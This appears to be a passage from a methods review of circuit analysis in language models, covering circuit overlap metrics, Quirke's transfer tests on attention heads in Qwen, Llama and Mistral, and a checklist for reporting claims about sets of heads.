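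Changing the search method produced even larger differences. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one gradient method found a circuit whose overlap with the reference circuit was only 0.071. But the seven circuits in this comparison had 3 to 12 connections each, and their outputs differed from the model's on 69% to 82% of prompts. Since none of them matched the model well, their low overlap is weak evidence about how stable a good circuit would be.

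The overlap of 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose as a minimum is very strict for small sets. Two sets of $n$ heads that share all but one have an overlap of:

$$\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

Two sets of five heads that differ by only one head have a Jaccard overlap of 0.67, and the overlap for a one-head difference reaches 0.8 only when each set has nine heads. For smaller sets, it is more informative to report how often each head appears and how well each version of the set performs.

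Méloux and colleagues also point out that instability has two possible causes. The data may be too noisy to identify the right circuit, or several circuits may explain the behaviour equally well, in which case more data won't settle the choice between them. Low overlap between masks from different seeds, or from different pairings of donor prompts, isn't enough to tell which cause applies.

### Heads that matter but don't transfer

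A set can pass all five tests without carrying a signal that works in a different prompt. Quirke tested for such a signal in five heads that had already passed three checks. First, zeroing the heads hurt performance on the target task more than on other tasks. Second, a simple classifier identified the kind of question from the heads' outputs with 76% to 93% accuracy. Third, restoring a zeroed head's normal output repaired most of the damage, often even when the output was restored only at the prompt's tokens.

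The second check is weaker than it seems because random heads from the same layers separated the kinds of question at least as well as the selected heads did. The third is weaker than it seems because restoring a head's output at every token undoes the ablation. To find which tokens matter, Quirke restored the output at the prompt tokens and at the answer tokens separately. For L0H0 in Qwen, on questions about clock times, restoring it at the prompt tokens repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer tokens repaired 6%.

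For the transfer test, Quirke copied a head's output from a source prompt into a target prompt with a different operation, such as subtracting hours instead of adding them. If the head carries the operation, the target's answer should change to match the source's operation. One control used a source with the same operation as the target but different wording, and another used a source with the same answer but a different operation.

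| Model and task | Head | Damage repaired by prompt tokens | Change in source answer's log-probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | L0H0 | 82% | +1.209 | Same-operation control rose more (+1.338) |
| Llama, digits | L0H5 | 100% | +0.001 | No effect |
| Llama, comparison | L8H11 | 95% | −0.210 | Wrong direction |
| Llama, comparison | L6H4 | 104% | −0.015 | Slightly in the wrong direction |
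| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 102% | +0.001 | No effect |
| Mistral, comparison | L8H1 | 95% | +0.126 | Control had a similar effect |

Two sets of five heads in Mistral also failed. The Qwen result would have looked like a success without the control. L0H0 is in the first layer, so it can read only the prompt's tokens and their positions. Moving its outputs probably moved information about the source's wording and numbers rather than the operation.

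Quirke also checked whether this kind of test could detect a signal that does transfer. In Qwen, adding a function vector to a prompt that left the task unclear raised the success rate on comparison questions from 26.7% to 80%. But when the prompt included an explicit instruction to do the opposite, the same vector never changed the result.

The second check used a small transformer that Quirke trained on addition and subtraction. In one of three training runs, the model formed a compact signal for the operation in the residual stream. Adding that signal raised how often the model switched to the other operation from 4% to 94%, while the best random control reached 33%. The other two runs formed no strong signal, so they were not usable as tests of the method.

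Another experiment in Qwen used two-step problems, such as $(a+b)\times c$. A direction in the residual stream clearly distinguished addition from subtraction in the first step, but adding it produced the other operation's answer in none of 32 attempts either way. The 95% upper limit on the true rate was 10.9%. A second form of the problem gave the same result.

Quirke concludes that necessity, readability, repair and transfer are separate kinds of evidence, and that passing the first three tests does not imply passing the fourth. Quirke does not rule out a transferable signal, because other components or larger groups of heads might carry it. The full transfer test covered only about eight of the 15 model-task combinations, and its results were reported without confidence intervals.

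### Could the signal work only in its own context?

Transfer may be too demanding a test, because a head might carry a real signal that later components can use only with other information from the same prompt. The lookup heads in hybrid models are an example, since their outputs depend on the first prompt's facts.

The target prompt also states its own operation, and heads outside the transplanted set may still carry that operation, as with the filter heads. The function vector worked in an unclear prompt but failed against an explicit instruction, which supports the same explanation.

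The reply is less convincing for the comparison task, where the two prompts had the same template and numbers and differed only in the relation, such as "largest" or "smallest". Since the context hardly changed, the better defence is that other heads outweighed the transplanted one. Researchers could test this by transplanting a larger set of heads, or by first removing the conflicting information from the target.

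The reply also doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. A head that writes the same vector on every prompt would harm the model when zeroed and repair it when restored, but carry no information about the operation. L0H5 and L25H12, whose transplants did almost nothing, could be heads like this. Mean ablation would help distinguish such heads from ones that carry the signal, because replacing a constant output with its average changes nothing.

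Even if the reply is right, it supports only some of the claims. We can still say that the model depends on these heads for the tested prompts, and that some of them matter while the model is processing the question. We can't say that they represent addition or select an operation without evidence that changing their outputs changes the operation. We also can't conclude that these models have no transferable signal for the operation.

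### What to report about a set of heads

Other researchers can check a claim about a set of heads if the report states:

- the exact model and checkpoint, the heads and how they are numbered, and whether the heads share keys and values
- the point and token positions of the intervention, the replacement value, and a check that it changes only the intended heads
- the prompt templates and corruptions, with the number of prompts used for selection and for testing
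- the selection rule, every setting tried, how the researchers chose the set's size, and the heads just below the cut-off
- the baseline score and the raw effects of each head, each pair and the whole set, with confidence intervals
- the effect of ablating the set with later components free to respond and with them held at their normal values
- the number of random sets, what they were matched on, and their full range
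- the results for every control task separately, using the same metric as the main task
- how membership and performance change with new prompts, seeds, donors and search settings
- any transfer tests, including failures, with their controls and evidence that the method can detect a signal known to transfer
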